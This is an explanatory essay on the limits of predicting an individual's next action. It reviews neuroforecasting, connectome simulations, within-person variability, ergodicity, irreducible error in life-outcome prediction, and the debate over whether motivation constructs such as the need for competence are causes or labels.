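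If the explanation is right, the readiness potential should be weak or absent when people have reasons for their choice. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 18 people who chose between pairs of charities by pressing a button. In some trials the chosen charity could receive $1,000, while in others both charities would receive $500 whichever button the person pressed. The researchers found a clear readiness potential before the presses that made no difference, but no reliable one before the choices that mattered.

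Participants had rated the charities before the experiment. When their choices had consequences, the ratings' consistency with those choices was 0.91, where 0.5 is chance, and it reached 0.99 when a person had rated the two charities very differently. For button presses that had no consequences, it was 0.52. So a few questions asked beforehand predicted consequential choices far better than brain scans have predicted arbitrary button presses.

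### Forecasting a market from a few brains

Brain measurements do better at forecasting what large groups will choose, which is called neuroforecasting. In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned 30 people while they looked at 36 documentary film projects seeking money on the website Kickstarter. The participants decided whether to contribute to each project from $5 the researchers had given them, and one of their decisions was carried out. After the scan, they rated how much they liked each project and how likely it was to succeed. Weeks later, 18 of the projects had reached their funding goals. The table shows how often each kind of data correctly predicted whether a project would reach its goal.

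| Basis of the prediction | Whether a participant contributed | Whether the project reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings (for the project's goal, also participants' choices) | 86.4% | 52.9% |
| Activity in selected brain regions | 57.8% | 59.1% |
| Activity across the whole brain | 58.7% | 67% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% |

Ratings predicted individual choices far more accurately than brain activity did, and adding brain activity to the ratings did not help. The ratings had an advantage, because people gave them after choosing and may have wanted to seem consistent. Brain activity predicted the projects' outcomes on Kickstarter better than the participants' ratings or choices did. A second experiment with 32 people and 36 other projects gave similar results, with an accuracy of 61.1% for selected brain regions and 55.8% for ratings and choices.

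The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that receives dopamine and responds when people anticipate something good. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps people weigh different considerations, predicted participants' own choices but not the outcome on Kickstarter. The researchers suggest that the initial emotional reaction to a project is much the same in most people, while later considerations are more personal. They express this as a sum:

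value to one person = value shared by most people + value particular to that person

A film about sharks might excite a participant, but she might decline to contribute because she is saving for a holiday. Her choice depends on both her excitement and her saving, but only her excitement is much help in predicting what other people will choose.

*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) tested this idea with larger groups. It used brain scans of 32 people viewing film projects to forecast the preferences of 2,956 internet users, and scans of 33 people watching online videos to forecast the preferences of 992. Brain activity explained 25% of the variance in the film projects' popularity, while the scanned people's own choices explained 10%. For the videos, the figures were 22% and 0.5%. In the film study, the scanned people's choices forecast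 the preferences of internet users with similar backgrounds, but not of users who were very different from them. Brain activity forecast both groups' preferences about equally well. Activity in the nucleus accumbens was also more similar across the scanned people than activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, as the theory predicts.

Researchers have used the same approach for music, advertisements, small loans and news summaries, according to *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*. The results are more convincing together than separately, because each experiment tests few items. With 36 projects, an accuracy of 67% means about 24 correct forecasts, and the true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 80%. The 2025 study's figures for variance explained are also probably too high, because they do not come from holdout data.

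A simpler method might have worked as well for the first set of Kickstarter projects. Of the projects pictured with a face, 83% reached their goal, compared with 17% of those pictured with a place and 50% of those pictured with text. Predicting success for faces and failure for places, and guessing at random for text, would have been right about 72% of the time. This is not a fair comparison, because nobody knew the rule beforehand, and nucleus accumbens activity still helped predict outcomes after the researchers controlled for picture type. But a company would want to know whether a scanner predicts better than an inexpensive study of past projects, and comparing brain activity with participants' ratings and choices does not show that.

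Neuroforecasting therefore gives little reason to expect better predictions of individuals. It succeeds by averaging brain measurements from 20 or more people, which captures what their brains have in common, but a forecast for one person depends heavily on how that person differs from others.

### Is a complete wiring diagram enough?

fMRI images are coarse because each point averages the activity of a great many neurons. Scientists can already test in small animals whether complete knowledge of a brain's structure allows much better predictions.

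The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Scientists still can't calculate what a worm will do from the map alone. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other neurons without a direct connection. The recorded responses predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than the wiring diagram did.

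Simulations have improved by adding this kind of information. In 2024 a Chinese team connected a model of the worm's nervous system to a simulated body, and the simulated worm zigzagged toward food as real worms do. The team had fitted the strengths of the connections to recordings from living worms, because the wiring diagram does not give them.

A larger test comes from the fruit fly. In 2024 an international group completed a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used this wiring, along with estimates of which chemical each neuron releases, to build a simple simulation of the whole brain. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to sugar in real flies and that flies need to start feeding. This is impressive because the model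 treats almost all neurons as identical. However, feeding is a reflex-like behavior that most flies perform in much the same way. The model cannot yet predict which of two pieces of fruit a particular fly will approach.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, each receiving inputs from around 10,000 others on average. *Hierarchies of description enable understanding of cognitive phenomena* argues that large datasets on the brain's wiring and activity have so far added very little to our understanding of how people think. Some neuroscientists expect this to change as the data improve.

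Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested that expectation on a computer chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s, has 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). It ran early Apple computers and, in a nearly identical version, Atari video games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out every connection, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly and record every transistor. They treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as the chip's behaviors and applied standard neuroscience methods.

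One method is to damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording tried this on a chip, disabling each transistor in turn and checking whether each of three games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others made no difference. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game. These transistors perform basic operations, such as helping to add two numbers, that are not specific to any game, but a researcher who did not know how the chip worked might think they had found a "Donkey Kong transistor".

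Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. A method that looks for patterns across all the transistors found the chip's internal clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but these findings revealed little about how the chip processes information. None of the methods produced the kind of explanation that an engineering student learns.

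Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is very different from a chip, and that simpler tasks than whole games might have given clearer results. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to understand. It is small, it has only one type of transistor, and the researchers could record and change anything in it. Researchers can also record and change anything in an artificial neural network, and they use probes to try to read upcoming actions from its activations.

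The chip also shows that it is possible to predict a system's behavior without understanding it. The simulation reproduced everything the chip did, even though the neuroscience methods could not explain it. Besides the wiring, the simulation required knowing exactly how each transistor turns its inputs into an output. Jonas and Kording knew this, but nobody can yet measure the equivalent for every neuron in a brain, and neurons also behave partly at random. The simulation also needed the program for each game. The same chip ran all three games, so nobody could have predicted from the wiring diagram alone which one would appear on the screen.

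## Why is one person's next action so hard to predict?

Better questionnaires and brain scans would make forecasts of a person's next action somewhat more accurate, but most of the error has other causes. People's intentions change from day to day and even hour to hour, and circumstances affect whether people act on those intentions. Relationships between variables that hold across people often don't hold for one person over time. Some of what affects the action also happens only after the forecaster has collected the data.

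### Measurement error

Random errors weaken any correlation, because no predictor can account for noise. A student may misread a question, for example, or forget how long she studied. Researchers can estimate what a correlation would be without such errors if they know each measure's reliability, the share of the variance in its scores that is not random error:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of predictor × reliability of outcome)

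If both measures have a reliability of 0.80, correcting for measurement error raises an observed correlation of 0.40 to 0.50. In the meta-analysis that Conner and Norman cite, correction raised the correlation between intentions and behavior only from 0.40 to 0.43, which increased the variance explained from 16% to 18%.

The correction may miss part of the problem, because it doesn't account for people who exaggerate how much they exercise or for questions too crude to pick up what matters. Researchers also often estimate reliability from how closely people's answers to several questions agree at one sitting, so an answer can count as perfectly reliable even if the person would have answered differently the next morning.

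### Change within one person

Researchers measure how much people change by asking them the same questions one or more times a day. They then divide the variance in the answers into differences between people and changes within each person. If one student always intends to exercise and another never does, all of the variance is between people, whereas if both intend to exercise on half of the days, all of it is within them.

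In two studies of exercise, more than half of the variance in intentions was within people, meaning that it came from the same person's intentions changing over time. *A Daily Process Analysis of Intentions and Physical Activity in College Students* followed 63 students for 14 days and found that 54% of the variance in their intentions and 67% of the variance in how much they exercised was within people. *From intention to behavior* (Knapova, Cho and colleagues, 2024) used activity trackers to follow 1,135 adults. Jekauc and colleagues report that 71% of the variance in intentions and 60% of the variance in daily steps in that study was within people.

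Intentions can also change within hours. In *The variability of emotions, physical complaints, intention, and self-efficacy*, older adults answered questions repeatedly during the day. About 66% of the variance in their intention to be active was within a single day, and only 2% was between days. A person's intention in the morning may therefore be a poor guide to their intention that afternoon.

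These figures limit what any lasting trait can predict. Suppose a forecaster knew each of the 63 students' true average level of exercise and predicted that amount every day. The forecasts would explain only the 33% of the variance that is between people. The limit is lower over shorter periods. *Self-regulatory moderators of the intention–behavior gap in physical activity* measured how active 228 young adults were in the hour after each of 20,491 phone prompts, and only about 20% of the variance was between people.

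Some of the remaining variance within each person is random error in their daily answers rather than real change. But some of the changes have identifiable causes. The 63 students' exercise varied with their intentions, how short of time they felt, and whether it was a weekend. Knapova and colleagues found that people's intentions were more weakly related to their step counts on days when they faced worse obstacles or had less support from others than usual. A forecaster could use this information, but would have to collect it every day.

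### Why results across people may not apply to one person

A relation found across people would be more useful for predicting one person's next action if it also held within each person. This is guaranteed only if the process is ergodic. Ergodicity requires that the same relations hold for everyone and that each person's average, variability and relations between variables stay the same over time (stationarity). Stationarity is unlikely for a student in the weeks before an exam.

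In the invented example below, three students rate how competent they feel from 0 to 10 and record how many hours they study each week.

| Student | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Correlation within the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | competence 2, 7 hours | competence 3, 6 hours | competence 4, 5 hours | −1 |
| Ben | competence 5, 10 hours | competence 6, 11 hours | competence 7, 10 hours | 0 |
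| Chloe | competence 8, 15 hours | competence 9, 14 hours | competence 10, 13 hours | −1 |

In any one week, students who feel more competent study longer, with a correlation of 0.99 across the three students. A researcher who surveyed them in week 1 would find that each extra point of competence goes with about 1.3 more hours of study. When Ana's competence rating rises to 4 in week 3, the researcher would therefore predict about 9 hours of study, but she studies for only 5. Perhaps Ana eases off once she feels she has mastered the material, and Chloe studies more than Ana every week because she likes the subject more.

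Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, looked for such differences in six datasets from the United States and the Netherlands. They calculated each correlation across people at each of many moments, and also within each person over time. The averages of the two kinds of correlation agreed in four of nine comparisons. In one group of 78 people, about half of whom had an anxiety disorder or depression, depressed mood and loss of pleasure correlated at 0.75 across people but at an average of 0.47 within them. The correlation between fear and avoiding activities was 0.46 across people and averaged 0.23 within them. It was negative for a few people, who seemed to avoid activities less when they were more afraid, as Lundh notes.

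The within-person correlations were also two to four times as spread out as the correlations across people. This is partly because each group correlation used largely the same people at a different moment, so the group correlations were likely to resemble one another. But the differences between individuals were still large, so the average correlation may not describe the person a forecaster wants to predict.

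The same problem affects research on exercise. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 adults in which healthier people were more active, yet people tended to become more active after their own health declined, especially at older ages. Perhaps feeling worse prompted some of them to exercise. *Associations Between Social Cognitive Determinants and Movement-Related Behaviors* describes a study of people around retirement in which the relationship between intending to be active and being active was positive for some people, negative for others and absent for others still.

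### The dispute over personality and situations

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether behavior depends more on the person or on the situation. In his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*, Walter Mischel reviewed research on traits such as conscientiousness and found that people behaved much less consistently than the idea of a trait suggested. For example, a child who cheats on a test may be honest at home. Researchers typically found a correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 between a personality questionnaire and behavior, which Mischel called the "personality coefficient."

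Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers had been trying to predict single occasions, which depend on many passing influences. As *Temporal Stability and Cross Situational* recounts, Epstein showed for several kinds of behavior that measurements become more reliable when researchers average them over more occasions. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If r is the correlation between behavior on one occasion and behavior on another, the correlation between the averages of two separate sets of k occasions is:

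reliability of an average = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If people's behavior on one occasion correlates 0.25 with their behavior on another, an average over ten occasions has a reliability of 10 × 0.25 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.25), or 0.77. This formula assumes that all the occasions are equally good samples of the person's behavior.

This reply answers a different question from the one in this section's heading. Forecasting someone's next action means predicting a single occasion, however many earlier ones are on record. The correlation between an average of k occasions and the next single occasion is the square root of the product of r and the average's reliability. The table shows both correlations when r is 0.25.

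| Occasions averaged | Correlation with the average of as many other occasions | Correlation with the next single occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.50 |

So Epstein and Mischel could both be right. Thirty observations predict a person's average over the next thirty occasions very well, but even unlimited observations explain only a quarter of the variance in what people do on the next occasion. Step counts show how quickly averages become reliable. *Variability of total step activity in children with cerebral palsy* found a reliability of 0.62 from two days of recording, and calculated that it would take about 5 days to reach 0.8 and 11 days to reach 0.9.

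Most personality researchers now accept that traits are real and that situations matter. Mischel and his colleague Yuichi Shoda went on to argue that people respond consistently to particular situations. One child might regularly become aggressive when other children tease him but not when an adult scolds him, while another child does the reverse. Even if the two were equally aggressive on average, someone who knew their patterns could predict fairly well what each would do in a given situation, but would also need to predict which situation each child was about to face.

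### Chance events and limited data

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, tried to find out why even the best models in the Fragile Families Challenge had predicted teenagers' grades poorly. They began by dividing the error of any prediction into two parts:

average squared error = irreducible error + learning error

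Irreducible error is the variance in outcomes among people whose recorded data are identical. A model makes the same prediction for all these people, so it cannot be right about all of them when their outcomes differ. Learning error is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with the same data.

Suppose only four children share a particular record, and they go on to earn grade averages of 2.0, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.0. The mean of the four is 3.0, and their squared distances from it average 0.625, which is the irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.8 for all four, its learning error is (2.8 − 3.0)², or 0.04. The total error is 0.665, of which a better method could remove only 0.04.

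To see where irreducible error comes from, the researchers interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the winning model had predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a happy early childhood with two employed parents. The model predicted that her grade average at age 15 would be 3.06, but it was 1.50 (Salganik and Edin, 2024, *The unpredictability of life outcomes*). The last data used for the prediction were collected when she was 9. After that, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed.

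A less dramatic event had a similar effect on Charles, who attended school online. He usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him, but in the term the prediction covered, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15. His mother then banned him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered.

Other errors came from facts the survey could have recorded but did not. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor got her ready for school each morning and her grandparents housed her and her mother. Some answer options were also too broad. At age 9, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother. This was the lowest of four options, and it did not distinguish her violent home from an ordinary distant relationship.

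People can easily find a plausible cause for an outcome after it has happened. The researchers reduced this risk by having someone who did not know the child's grades lead each interview. But the interviews cannot show how much the missing facts would have improved the predictions. Another child whose father died might have kept up her grades, and then knowing about the death would have helped less than Bella's story suggests. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions.

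Adding more questions also makes learning harder. The contestants had thousands of variables but only 2,121 children with grades to learn from. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed for interactions only between pairs of them, the model would have 500,500 numbers to estimate. More questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error. Adding more children would reduce only the learning error. In the Dutch contest to predict births, the register model improved little beyond about 100,000 people, which suggests that most of its remaining error came from what the registers left out.

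Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling any of this error irreducible without adding "given these data." Lola's neighbor contributed to irreducible error only because nobody had asked about her. Yan and Rahal separate error from missing knowledge (epistemic), which better data or models could remove, from error due to true randomness (aleatoric). They argue that researchers can never know how much of the error is aleatoric, because they can't know what people will learn to measure. They also worry that calling outcomes unpredictable could discourage people from developing forecasts that might help prevent harm.

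Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error in nearly the same way, as error that nobody can remove without changing the prediction task, so the disagreement is partly about the word. Yan and Rahal are right that the word can mislead, but if nobody can know how much error is truly random, we can't assume that most of it is removable. A forecaster also has to work with the data available when the forecast is needed. For that purpose, Bella's father's death was unpredictable, even if some future medical test could have given warning of it.

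### Reactions to being observed or predicted

People can also change their behavior because someone is studying it, which psychologists call reactivity. Sometimes this makes them easier to predict. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, asking people how much they would regret not using a sports center made their intentions predict their use of it better. A question about regret had the same effect for cervical screening. But researchers in such a study may then measure a stronger link between intention and behavior than exists among people nobody has questioned.

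Being observed does not always noticeably change how people behave. *Isolating the role of researcher observation on reactivity* compared people's step counts in the two weeks before they joined a study with their counts in the two weeks they were in it. They averaged 8,087 steps a day before the study and 8,198 during it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Participants already had step records when they joined, so any effect of starting to count steps might have worn off by then.

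Telling people a forecast can be more disruptive. Suppose students avoid a crowded library, so the share who go tonight is 80% minus half the share the forecaster announces. If the forecaster announces 80%, only 40% will go. But a forecast of about 53% will come true, since 80 minus half of 53 is about 53. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, proved that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome stays within fixed limits and responds smoothly to the forecast. The forecaster still has to know how people will respond to find it.

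The proof does not cover a yes-or-no forecast about one person, because that person's response can jump from one extreme to the other. If a stubborn student always does the opposite of any prediction she hears, telling her either "you will study tonight" or "you will not study tonight" makes the forecast false. The forecaster could still be right by keeping the prediction from her. This limits public predictions, but it can't explain the poor results in contests such as the Fragile Families Challenge, which tested predictions of outcomes that had already happened.

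### Where individual prediction works

Lundberg and colleagues suggest that predictions may be more accurate over very short periods, such as a day, or when past outcomes are a good guide to future ones. Daily movement meets both conditions. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and their colleagues analyzed the mobile phone records of 50,000 people. They calculated from the regularity of each person's movements that an ideal method could predict someone's location, to the nearest phone tower, up to 93% of the time. Guessing the person's most frequent location at that hour of the week was right about 70% of the time. Much of this accuracy comes from hours when people stay where they are, such as when they are asleep at home.

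Other routines are stable enough for a short record to be useful. *Number of daily measurements needed to estimate habitual step count levels* used data from 212,048 adults in an exercise program in Singapore and recommends at least three daily measurements to estimate how much someone usually walks. *Do older English adults exhibit day-to-day compensation in sedentary time* found that each person's daily sitting time was mostly a fairly stable amount, with a small carry-over from the day before. Predicting a person's usual amount could therefore work reasonably well.

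Intentions can also help predict behavior over a few hours. Inauen et al. (2016) asked 45 young adults about their intentions and their snacking five times a day for a week. When a person's intention to avoid unhealthy snacks was one point stronger, they ate about half as many on average. This compares the same person at different times, so lasting differences between people cannot explain it, but the link may have been weaker for some of the 45.

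Person-specific models try to deal with such differences by learning from one individual's data. A simple one for a student might be:

tomorrow's study hours = a + b × today's hours + c × today's feeling of competence

A general model uses the same a, b and c for everyone. A person-specific model estimates them separately for each student, so c could be positive for one and negative for another. This avoids the error in the forecast for Ana, but it means estimating each number from far less data. Some methods therefore combine the two approaches. They give the student's own estimate a weight of w and the group average a weight of 1 − w:

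w = (spread of true effects among students)² ÷ ((spread of true effects among students)² + (standard error of her estimate)²)

Suppose the true value of c has a standard deviation of 0.20 among students, and the researcher can estimate one student's value from 60 days of data with a standard error (the typical size of the estimation error) of 0.13. The student's own estimate then gets a weight of 0.70 in the forecast. With only 15 days of data, the standard error doubles to 0.26 and the weight falls to 0.37, so the forecast relies mainly on data from other students.

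Jekauc and colleagues want person-specific models to become central to research on intentions. They argue mostly that these models describe individuals better, and do not test whether they also forecast better. Emorie Beck and Joshua Jackson came closer to such a test in 2022, when they fitted separate models to 104 young adults and predicted when each would later feel lonely, procrastinate or study. Many of the predictions were accurate, and the most useful predictors differed greatly from person to person.

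Accurate predictions alone do not show that a model needs to be person-specific, since always predicting what a student usually does can also be right most of the time. A person-specific model should have to beat both that rule and a general model given the same person's history. Centaur is one such general model, because it uses a new person's earlier choices without retraining.

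## Are motives causes of behavior or names for patterns in it?

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether motives cause behavior, but a motive could help predict behavior either way. A teacher can call a student "driven" and expect her to keep working hard, whether or not anything inside her corresponds to the word. The answer does affect how to improve predictions. If the need for competence causes behavior, measuring it better should help, but if it only names a pattern, researchers should instead measure whatever produces the pattern.

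### The black-box argument

Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, argue that many motives are only names for patterns in behavior. They criticize "high-level" motives, which psychologists use to explain a wide range of complex behavior. Their main example is the need for competence. Monkeys work at puzzles, people study a subject for years, and both explore when they expect no obvious reward. Hunger cannot explain any of this, so psychologists attribute it to a need to master the environment.

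Psychologists usually treat a high-level motive, such as the need to master one's surroundings, as the cause of a behavior. Murayama and Jach call such a motive a black box because psychologists do not describe how it produces the behavior. Saying that a student explores because she has a motive to master her surroundings does not explain what the motive is or how it leads her to explore. It is like imagining a small person inside her who wants to explore, and whose wanting would also need an explanation. Hunger is less of a black box because researchers can link it to a lack of food. Murayama and Jach think the comparison with hunger makes high-level motives seem more solid than they are, since no simple bodily state corresponds to them.

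Psychologists don't know what the need for competence consists of, so they can define it only by the behavior it is meant to explain. This makes it hard to say where one motive ends and another begins. Self-efficacy, self-esteem and intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) overlap with the need for competence, and theorists cannot settle whether they are parts of it or separate. Statistics don't settle this either. If adding a competence questionnaire to a self-esteem questionnaire improves a forecast, the two must measure something different, but the improvement doesn't show what the difference is.

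Unclear boundaries also make it hard to estimate a motive's effect. Suppose students who feel more competent score 6 points higher on a math exam, but only 2 points higher when researchers compare students with the same self-esteem. If self-esteem is a separate influence on both competence and scores, the effect of feeling competent is closer to 2 points. If self-esteem is part of feeling competent, the comparison removes some of the effect, and 6 is the better estimate. Researchers cannot choose between these estimates without knowing whether the need for competence includes self-esteem.

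Murayama and Jach conclude that the need for competence is a label people give to regularities in behavior and feelings. These regularities come from mental computations, the steps by which a mind turns what it perceives and remembers into action.

Murayama and Jach do not accuse the theories of circular reasoning, as in "she seeks challenges because she has a need for challenge." Someone who infers a need for competence from watching people solve puzzles can predict that they will also seek feedback, before anyone has observed them doing so. Murayama and Jach also accept that motivation questionnaires help predict outcomes such as grades and career choices. They think the questions measure parts of the underlying process, such as how good it feels to learn something, and the total score reflects how well the whole process works in a particular person. Both sides therefore expect motives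 to correlate with behavior, so these correlations cannot settle the dispute.

### A model without a need for competence

As an example of what could replace the need for competence, Murayama and Jach describe a model of how people seek information, which Murayama published in 2022. It treats information as a reward, like food or money, and has five steps:

1. A person notices a gap in her knowledge.
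2. She estimates, usually without being aware of it, how rewarding the missing information would be.
3. If the estimate is high enough, she looks for the information.
4. Finding it feels good, so she expects more from similar information in the future.
5. Her new knowledge makes her aware of further gaps, and the process starts again.

Suppose a student reading about the French Revolution realizes that she doesn't know why bread had become so expensive. She expects 4 points of satisfaction from the answer, which seems worth the effort, so she looks it up and gets 8. Murayama and Jach don't give a formula for how her expectation changes, but the one used for dopamine neurons would work. With a learning rate of 0.5, she will expect 4 + 0.5 × (8 − 4), or 6 points, from the next question of this kind. She has also learned that harvests had failed, and now wonders why the government didn't import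 more grain. After a few months of this, her teacher might say she has a strong need for competence, although no part of the model represents such a need. Researchers have built some models of this kind into robots to imitate how young children explore.

The model also separates exploration from lasting interest, which psychologists attribute to the same need. People explore because they expect new information to be rewarding, but they stay interested for years because each answer leads to new questions. This implies that a student who enjoyed finding things out but quickly forgot them might explore a lot without developing a lasting interest, which a single score for her need for competence would not show.

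A less drastic option is to keep the need for competence but define it more precisely. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) divides it into four parts: having an effect on one's surroundings, using one's skills, performing tasks well and becoming more capable. It matches each part to existing mathematical models from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. This supports the complaint that the need is vague, since self-determination theory treats it as one thing, but it suggests that psychologists could fix this without giving up the construct.

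### Do existing theories already describe the process?

The journal published 25 commentaries on Murayama and Jach's article, and several motivation researchers replied that their field had opened the black box decades ago. Michael Richter and Guido Gendolla, and separately Jutta Heckhausen and Falko Rheinberg, point to John Atkinson's 1957 model of achievement. In a simplified form, it is:

attraction of a task = (hope for success − fear of failure) × P × (1 − P)

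P is the person's estimate of their chance of success. The formula includes 1 − P because people take more pride in succeeding at difficult tasks. P × (1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls to 0.09 when P is 10% or 90%. A student whose hope is stronger than her fear should therefore prefer tasks of medium difficulty, while a student whose fear is stronger should find those tasks the least attractive. Heckhausen and Rheinberg argue that researchers need a theory like this to explain why the same situation attracts one person and frightens another. Without one, researchers could study mental computations and still not know which differences among people and situations matter.

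Murayama and Jach respond that Atkinson's formula describes what people do but not how they do it. They compare this to knowing that a system multiplies numbers without knowing its method. To calculate 7 × 48, it could add 7 forty-eight times or add 7 × 40 and 7 × 8. Researchers could tell which by timing it, because repeated addition takes longer for larger multipliers. Similarly, Atkinson's formula does not explain how a student estimates her chance of success or how that estimate changes as she works.

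They admit that this is a matter of degree, and that their own example does not explain how people detect gaps in their knowledge. This makes it harder to dismiss the older theories as black boxes. Atkinson's formula also yields a definite prediction about how two people will differ. The information-seeking model could do so only if researchers first estimated how rewarding each person finds different kinds of information.

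### Can a motive be a cause if something else does the work?

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino (2025), in *Motivational constructs*, argues that motives can be real causes even if they work through computations. On a common view of causation, one thing causes another if changing the first is an effective way to change the second. Making people thirsty changes how much they drink, so thirst is a cause of drinking. If changing the need for competence changes how much people explore, then that need is a cause of exploration. Scarantino adds that if motives were not causes because computations carry them out, then computations would not be causes either, because neurons carry them out, and in the end only subatomic particles would cause anything.

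Murayama and Jach reply that an experiment shows the effect of a treatment, which may not be the effect of the motive. If teachers learn to support their students' autonomy and the students then work harder, the training worked, but not necessarily by satisfying a need for autonomy. Experiments on intentions have the same problem, since some treatments changed behavior while hardly changing intentions. This is a good reason to be cautious about particular experiments, but not an answer to the objection about lower levels. Scarantino seems to be right about that, since turning up a thermostat warms a house even though the boiler produces the heat.

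Scarantino objects instead that the need for competence covers too much. A student exploring majors and a rat exploring a maze may have little in common. Chemists can make useful generalizations about water because it is all H₂O, but air is too mixed for that, and the need for competence may be more like air. In practice, this is close to Murayama and Jach's position. If the need is a mixture of different things, knowing its overall strength may tell us little about any one behavior.

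Kennon Sheldon and Richard Ryan, a co-founder of self-determination theory, argue that high-level goals also shape the computations below them. Someone who decides to become a researcher, for example, will organize many daily activities around that goal. Murayama and Jach accept that specific goals set by a situation can have this influence. They doubt that a general need for competence does, because they see no good evidence of a brain signal that steers many different behaviors toward competence.

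### Exchanging one black box for several smaller ones

Some critics accept much of the argument but doubt that computational models solve the problem. Brendan Schuetze and Luke Rutten agree that motives are not literally causes, but say one can still ask why people find information rewarding. Ezgi Ozgan and Jedediah Allen suspect that the proposal replaces one large black box with several smaller ones. Nathalie André and Roy Baumeister observe that people are aware they don't know the phone numbers of distant strangers, but don't want to learn them. A gap in knowledge leads someone to act only if they want to fill it, so the model still needs a motive.

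Murayama and Jach concede that their model contains something like a motive, a tendency to seek rewarding information. They think smaller black boxes are still progress, because researchers can then test, for example, whether novelty or uncertainty makes information rewarding. They compare motives to drugs that save lives although nobody knows how the drugs work. Understanding how they work could lead to better drugs, and understanding motivation could perhaps lead to better ways of helping people learn. This is a reasonable defense of the research, but a forecaster would still have to learn what each person finds rewarding.

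Schuetze and Rutten also argue that a theory should be useful to teachers and managers, even if this makes it less accurate. Detailed models of school learning from the 1960s and 1970s had little influence because even researchers found them hard to understand, while simpler ideas such as growth mindset became popular in schools. But popularity is weak evidence of usefulness, since the growth mindset programs tested in recent English and Canadian trials did not raise grades.

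### Beliefs and desires as tools for prediction

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to justify talking about beliefs and desires without first finding them in the brain. *Intentional Systems* (1971) examines systems whose behavior people can explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them, such as a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's next move from its circuits or program, but it is usually more practical to assume that it wants to win and will choose a good move. Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance.

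Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it means to have a belief. On the realist view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person. On the other view, it is more like having style or talent, which depends partly on who is judging. Dennett takes a position in between. He argues that anything has beliefs if its behavior can be reliably predicted by attributing beliefs and desires to it. The patterns that make these predictions work are real, but someone who never thinks in terms of beliefs and desires will not see them.

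In an example from Dennett, a woman's husband phones to say he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian who could calculate the path of every particle, but knew nothing about beliefs and desires, would find it miraculous that this prediction came true.

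Realists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor think the strategy works because beliefs and desires really are inner causes. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote Dennett's summary of an opposing consensus that beliefs and desires do not strictly exist, but that talking about them is "practically indispensable." Murayama and Jach take a similar view of high-level motives, agreeing with another commentator, Marko Jurjako, that these are useful fictions, like the equator or the average person.

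If predictive success justifies attributing a motive, then the justification for motivation constructs is weak, because they explain only a modest share of the differences in what people do. Everyday predictions like the one about the wine are easier, because almost anyone in the husband's situation would do much the same thing, whereas motivation researchers usually try to predict how people in similar situations will differ. Beliefs and desires can therefore be indispensable for understanding what people are doing and still be a poor guide to who will exercise more.

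### Do models of the process predict individuals better?

These views suggest different ways to predict whether a student will study tonight. If her need for competence is a real and fairly uniform cause, measuring it more precisely should help. If it is a label, a forecaster should find out which questions her recent reading has raised and how rewarding she found earlier answers. Someone following Dennett would ask what she wants and believes this evening, including whether she thinks she has an exam tomorrow.

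Christophe Gernigon and his colleagues, who also commented on the article, doubt that detailed prediction is possible. They think motivation arises from many influences that affect one another, so a tiny change in one can produce an abrupt shift in behavior. If they are right, a good model should reproduce the typical pattern of a person's ups and downs but could not be expected to forecast each one.

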